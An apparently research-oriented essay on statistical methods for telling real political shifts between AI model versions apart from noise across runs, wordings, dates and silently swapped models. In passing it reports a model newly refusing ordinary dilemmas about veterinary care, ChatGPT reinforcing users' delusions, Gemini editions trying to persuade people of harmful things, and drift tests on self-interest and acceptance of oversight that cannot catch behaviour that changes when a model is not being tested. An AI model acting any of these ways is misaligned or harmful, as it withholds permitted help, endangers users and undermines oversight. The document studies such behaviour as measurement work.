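The softening may matter even if GPT-4 took the same sides as GPT-3.5. Pollsters ask people how strongly they hold an opinion because strength is part of the opinion, and a person who went from strongly to mildly supporting a wealth tax would have changed their view. Users may also notice the softening. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers saw less slant in a model's answers when the model had been prompted to be neutral.

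The reply is a strong one, but a questionnaire can't show that users would notice a difference. Users read a few paragraphs of text and never see the model choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree". *Framing the Narrative* found that forced-choice scores poorly predict how far a model leans in free text, so a version that chooses milder answers may argue as forcefully as its predecessor. A user who only wants to know which side the model takes gets the same answer whether it agrees or strongly agrees.

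If the shift consists of softening, "towards the centre" describes it better than "rightward", although the model may not have adopted any centrist position.

### What a comparison of versions should report

A researcher who has the individual answers can separate the two kinds of change by scoring each version twice. The first score, S, uses the answers as given. For the second, D, the researcher replaces every strong answer with the mild answer on the same side. Since D ignores intensity, the difference S − D is the part of the score that comes from strong answers, and the shift splits exactly into two parts:

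S(new) − S(old) = [D(new) − D(old)] + [(S − D)(new) − (S − D)(old)]

The first bracket is the change in direction and the second is the change in intensity. In the worked example above, the successor that softened every answer has a D of -4.87, the same as the original, so its whole three-point shift is a change in intensity. The successor that switched sides on three statements has a D of about -2.9, so about two points of its three-point shift come from direction. The third comes from intensity, because a smaller share of its strong answers point left.

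The net change in direction can hide reversals that cancel out, so results for individual statements are also useful. Under these weights, a change in intensity on one side moves the economic score by at most 0.375 points per statement, while a change of side moves it by at least 0.5. For a single pair of answer sheets, the size of each statement's contribution therefore shows which kind of change occurred. With repeated runs, the researcher should report how often each version's answers fell on each side, because a measure based only on the most frequent answer can make a tiny change look like a full reversal.

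Strong answers should be counted separately for each side, since they can cancel out when combined. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which about a quarter of a model's answers to ambiguous questions strongly endorsed a stereotype, and almost as many rejected it just as strongly. The study also found that the design of the answer scale mainly changed how strongly models answered and had less effect on which side they took. Two versions should therefore get the same answer options, or a change of scale could be mistaken for a change in how strongly the model answers.

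Levy Yeyati and colleagues also check whether a difference depends on a few statements. They recalculate it 10,000 times, each time using a new set of statements drawn at random from the questionnaire, with repeats allowed and the total number unchanged. If the difference often disappears or reverses, it depends heavily on which statements the test includes. They applied this check to differences between languages. Between English and Spanish, five statements accounted for 57 percent of the total movement on the economic axis. For two versions of a model, the same check would help distinguish a general softening, which spreads small changes over many statements, from a change of position on a few issues.

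## Whether a shift exceeds ordinary variation between runs and dates

Splitting a shift into direction and intensity only makes sense if the two versions differ. Even without a new version, a model's score changes between runs, wordings, and dates. A shift is evidence of a difference between versions only if it is larger than these variations combined. The best-documented comparison, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tests the shift only against variation between runs.

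### What a hundred runs of one prompt can establish

Weber and colleagues treated their runs as independent, which is reasonable because the API keeps no memory from one run to the next. GPT-3.5's economic scores had a standard deviation of 0.78 and GPT-4's had one of 0.43. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages (its typical error) is

√(0.78²/100 + 0.43²/100) ≈ 0.09

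The shift of 1.19 points is about 13 times as large. Researchers usually call a difference significant at about two standard errors, so random variation between runs cannot explain this one.

But the calculation only predicts what would happen if someone ran the same prompt another 100 times. Suppose each version's average also varies from one wording to another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the two versions react to wording independently. The 0.5 is purely illustrative, not a measurement of these snapshots, though it isn't extravagant: Röttger and colleagues moved a GPT-3.5 score by 1.7 points by changing how they asked for its opinion. Because Weber and colleagues used one shared wording, the standard error becomes

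√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.71

The shift is now 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold. The table shows how other designs would perform under the same assumption.

| Runs per version | Error from runs | Error from wording | Total error | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of one wording, wording ignored | 0.09 | Not counted | 0.09 | 13 |
| 100 of one wording | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
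| 10,000 of one wording | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 10 of each of ten wordings | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 4.9 |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold does not reduce the error, but spreading the original 100 runs over ten wordings cuts it by two thirds. This calculation pessimistically assumes that the two versions react independently to wording. If the correlation between their reactions were 0.9, a single wording would give as small an error as ten do here. The shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may therefore be well established or barely distinguishable from noise, depending on this correlation, which nobody measured.

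Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much uncertainty the usual standard errors miss when AI models do the grading. In applications to safety and ideology, these errors were 53 to 70 percent too small because they ignored the choice of judge and the phrasing of the prompt. Messing also tested 95 percent confidence intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers. As the amount of data grew, the usual intervals contained the true value less and less often, because more data narrows an interval without correcting the bias from the judge or the phrasing.

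The same reasoning applies to dates, so a hundred runs on one afternoon are in effect a single observation of how the service behaved that afternoon.

### How much an unchanged model varies

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* provides a baseline for how much answers vary when a question is repeated. As part of a much larger experiment on moral dilemmas, three models received identical prompts again days or weeks later.

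| Model | Time between runs | Same answer | Change in average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% | -0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% | -0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

The last column uses a scale from -1 to +1. Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average position hardly moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The changes look random rather than gradual, since Luna's answers agreed no better after about three days (82.5 percent) than after about two weeks (85.7 percent). However, the three-day figure is based on only 126 answers.

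A researcher who asked two versions of a model like Luna each question once could therefore find that 14 percent of the answers had changed even if the versions were identical. This rate differs so much between models that researchers have to measure it on the model they are testing. Chen and colleagues measured it for the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by Kaplan's account the same version gave a different answer on 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeats.

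Averages over many questions are steadier than results for any one question. On one of the dilemmas, a measure of how inconsistently Luna answered yes and no changed by 0.17 between two rounds of identical prompts. A claim that a new version's position on abortion or tariffs has changed needs a baseline of ordinary variation for that topic, which will usually be larger than the baseline for the overall score.

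Vasilyev collected a month of ratings of presidential actions with one instrument, so the ratings can be compared between runs, dates and models, though he did not vary the wording of the prompt. Each figure in the table is the average distance between two ratings of the same action, on the scale from -5 to +5.

| Ratings compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same model, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.55 |
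| Same model, 25 days apart (Claude and Gemini) | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Mistral, 25 days apart | About 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, same day | 0.38 |
| Other pairs of models, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The ratings changed less over 25 days than they did between models, except for Mistral. But ratings collected 25 days apart differed clearly more than ratings collected on the same day, so a study that tests two versions a month apart needs the 25-day difference as its baseline.

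Much of that increase appeared after a single day. Ratings from consecutive days were 0.08 to 0.20 points further apart than ratings from the same day, and the next 24 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14, excluding Mistral. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs, and he attributes most of the one-day increase to the shuffling. His design can't fully separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of a day passing, but one more day of news seems unlikely to change a model's view of something Obama did.

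These distances add up movements in both directions, so they don't translate directly into a political shift. A model that began rating half of each president's actions more favorably and the other half less favorably would show a large distance with no change in its left-right balance. The distances are most useful for judging changes on individual items. For example, Gemini gave the same action opposite signs in almost 4 percent of same-day repeats, nearly as often as two different models disagreed on the sign (4.3 percent). If a new version of Gemini reversed the sign on one action, that alone would be very weak evidence of a shift.

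### Changes under an unchanged name

Mistral's figure is so high because its chatbot changed during the experiment. On September 27, 2026, Vasilyev's account moved to a new edition of the company's chat service, which renamed the incognito mode and, a day later, dropped the separate option for extended thinking. His prompts stayed the same. The average distance of the ratings of presidential actions from zero fell from 3.20 points to 2.50, and the model's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Mistral does not state which model runs the new service, so this may well have been a new version released without a version number.

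The daily ratings jumped once and then stayed at the new level. A researcher with only one measurement from early September and one from October could have mistaken the jump for a gradual change of outlook.

Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 each day how recent its knowledge was. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer and it rated hypothetical reforms as less beneficial. These differences suggest that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The size of its ratings of presidential actions barely changed, though, so an unannounced substitution does not necessarily affect every score.

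The largest documented change of this kind comes from a study outside politics. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played an impressionable user in 20-turn conversations about topics such as conspiracies and manic ideas. GPT-5 then graded ChatGPT's replies for negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help.

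The researchers tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 with the same 14 opening messages that an earlier benchmark had used in mid-August. In August, the model had shown roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October the positive behaviour far outweighed the negative. GPT-4o hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the shift.

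OpenAI says gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the company probably redirected the alias between the two tests. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance. Two political studies that tested "GPT-5" through this alias, one in August and one in October, could both have been correct in reaching opposite conclusions.

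Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, where additional instructions and filters may apply. If researchers tested an old version in the ChatGPT interface and its successor through the API, the shift they measured would include that difference.

Dated snapshots, which Aksoy and colleagues' framework requires, avoid the problem of redirected aliases but do not guarantee identical behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. With step-by-step reasoning off, the effect of answer-option order fell from 0.176 to 0.091 over seven weeks. The gap between the model's answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" stayed at 0.273. The estimated drop in the order effect is imprecise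 because it comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, but two larger comparisons show a similar drop.

The change was more obvious with reasoning at its low setting. The model reasoned before 59 percent of its answers in June and before none in August. By August it had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care. Anthropic warns that the systems around a model can cause minor differences, but a model that stops reasoning before it answers could easily score differently on a political test.

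The paper recommends repeating part of the earlier measurement whenever researchers combine data from different dates. For example, an old version might score -5.0 on the economic axis in spring and its successor -4.2 in autumn. If the old version scores -4.5 when retested in autumn, only 0.3 points of the 0.8-point shift comes from the change in version. The Brookings comparison with Rozado's earlier scores lacks this check.

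Once a model version is retired, researchers can no longer rerun it to check whether a shift exceeds ordinary variation. During the work on *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measured how readily models try to persuade people of harmful things, Google twice replaced the Gemini models available through its cloud service and withdrew earlier ones. The researchers were able to test three editions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated March, May and June 2025. The May edition attempted persuasion on extreme topics very often, while the June edition did so about 50 percentage points less often in categories such as physical violence. The name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" alone is therefore not enough to identify which edition was tested.

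OpenAI has shut down the two snapshots that Weber and colleagues compared, so outsiders can no longer measure how much each snapshot's scores varied between dates.

### How often successive versions differ by more than chance

A difference that clearly exceeds the noise may still be weak evidence of a trend if most new versions differ from their predecessors anyway. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and safety, none of them political. They gave three successive generations of each of four open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) the same 200 questions from each benchmark, under three prompts, which produced 40 comparisons between adjacent generations.

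Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, the researchers pooled the answers from a model's three generations and calculated a single rate of correct answers for each benchmark and prompt. They then used that rate to simulate every generation's answers at random, 5,000 times. With no real difference between generations, the simulated scores changed by an average of 2.2 points, and this average exceeded 3.3 points in only one simulation in a thousand.

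The baseline is rough because it treats each generation's answers as separate random draws, although every model answered the same questions. Fan and colleagues say it could be too high or too low. It also doesn't measure variation between runs, because the models always took the most probable token, so repeated runs would have given nearly the same score. Still, the observed changes were 3.6 times as large as the baseline, and the average change stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model line.

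The changes had no common direction. Scores fell in 47.5 percent of the comparisons, and Qwen's score on truthfulness rose from 42.5 percent to 51.3 and then fell to 24.7. All the models were small (12 billion parameters at most), and the successors sometimes differed in size as well as training.

If political scores behave in the same way, two versions will almost certainly differ significantly, and the newer one will have an even chance of being further right. Three successive updates would all move right by chance one time in eight. This weakens any argument from a single pair of versions, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however precisely researchers measure the difference. It would be harder to dismiss a shift as chance if several successive releases moved in the same direction, or if models from several companies moved together.

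### An instrument with a stated precision

Kaplan calibrated questions about self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests much as a laboratory technician checks a scale. Before trusting the scale, the technician weighs the same object twice, weighs an object of known mass, and notes the smallest difference the scale can register.

He first had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. Since both came from the same model, any difference was noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of 40 such comparisons, the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. Researchers studying political shifts could use this null test to learn how often their method reports a shift where none exists.

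The second step was to create changes of known strength by varying how much of the medical advice in the models' training was harmful. A political equivalent would be to train copies of an open model on different known shares of right-leaning answers and check that the measured shift grows with the share.

Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80 percent of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions on each topic, each in six paraphrases, it ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest and oversight. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Extra paraphrases help much less because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be correlated. For this reason, Kaplan counted questions, not replies, as independent evidence. A better judge would also have helped little, since most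 of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers.

By the same rule, the size of shift a study can reliably detect depends on which sources of error it counts. For Weber and colleagues' economic scores, 2.8 standard errors is 0.25 points if only variation between runs is counted. Adding the illustrative 0.5 points of variation between wordings raises it to 2.0 points, so a real shift of 1.19 points would often go undetected.

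When Kaplan reports no change, he also states how large a change his test could have missed. He found, for example, that one of his retrained models was within 3 points of its reference on self-interest. Few political comparisons give such a bound. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found almost identical English economic scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 (-5.65 and -5.71) from four runs each. If those runs varied as much as Weber and colleagues' runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the true shift could be up to about 0.8 points to the left or 0.7 to the right. This range does not account for variation due to wording.

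Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Kaplan could avoid this in most of his experiments by running the models side by side, but users of a commercial API can't choose the server. Their best substitute is to alternate questions between the old and new versions over the same hours and repeat the comparison on other days.

Kaplan tested two small open models that he had retrained himself, so how well the method works on a company's own updates is unknown. The method also can't detect a change that appears only when the model doesn't recognise the questions as a test. But the null test requires only access to the model, so anyone can run it on a commercial version until the provider withdraws that version.
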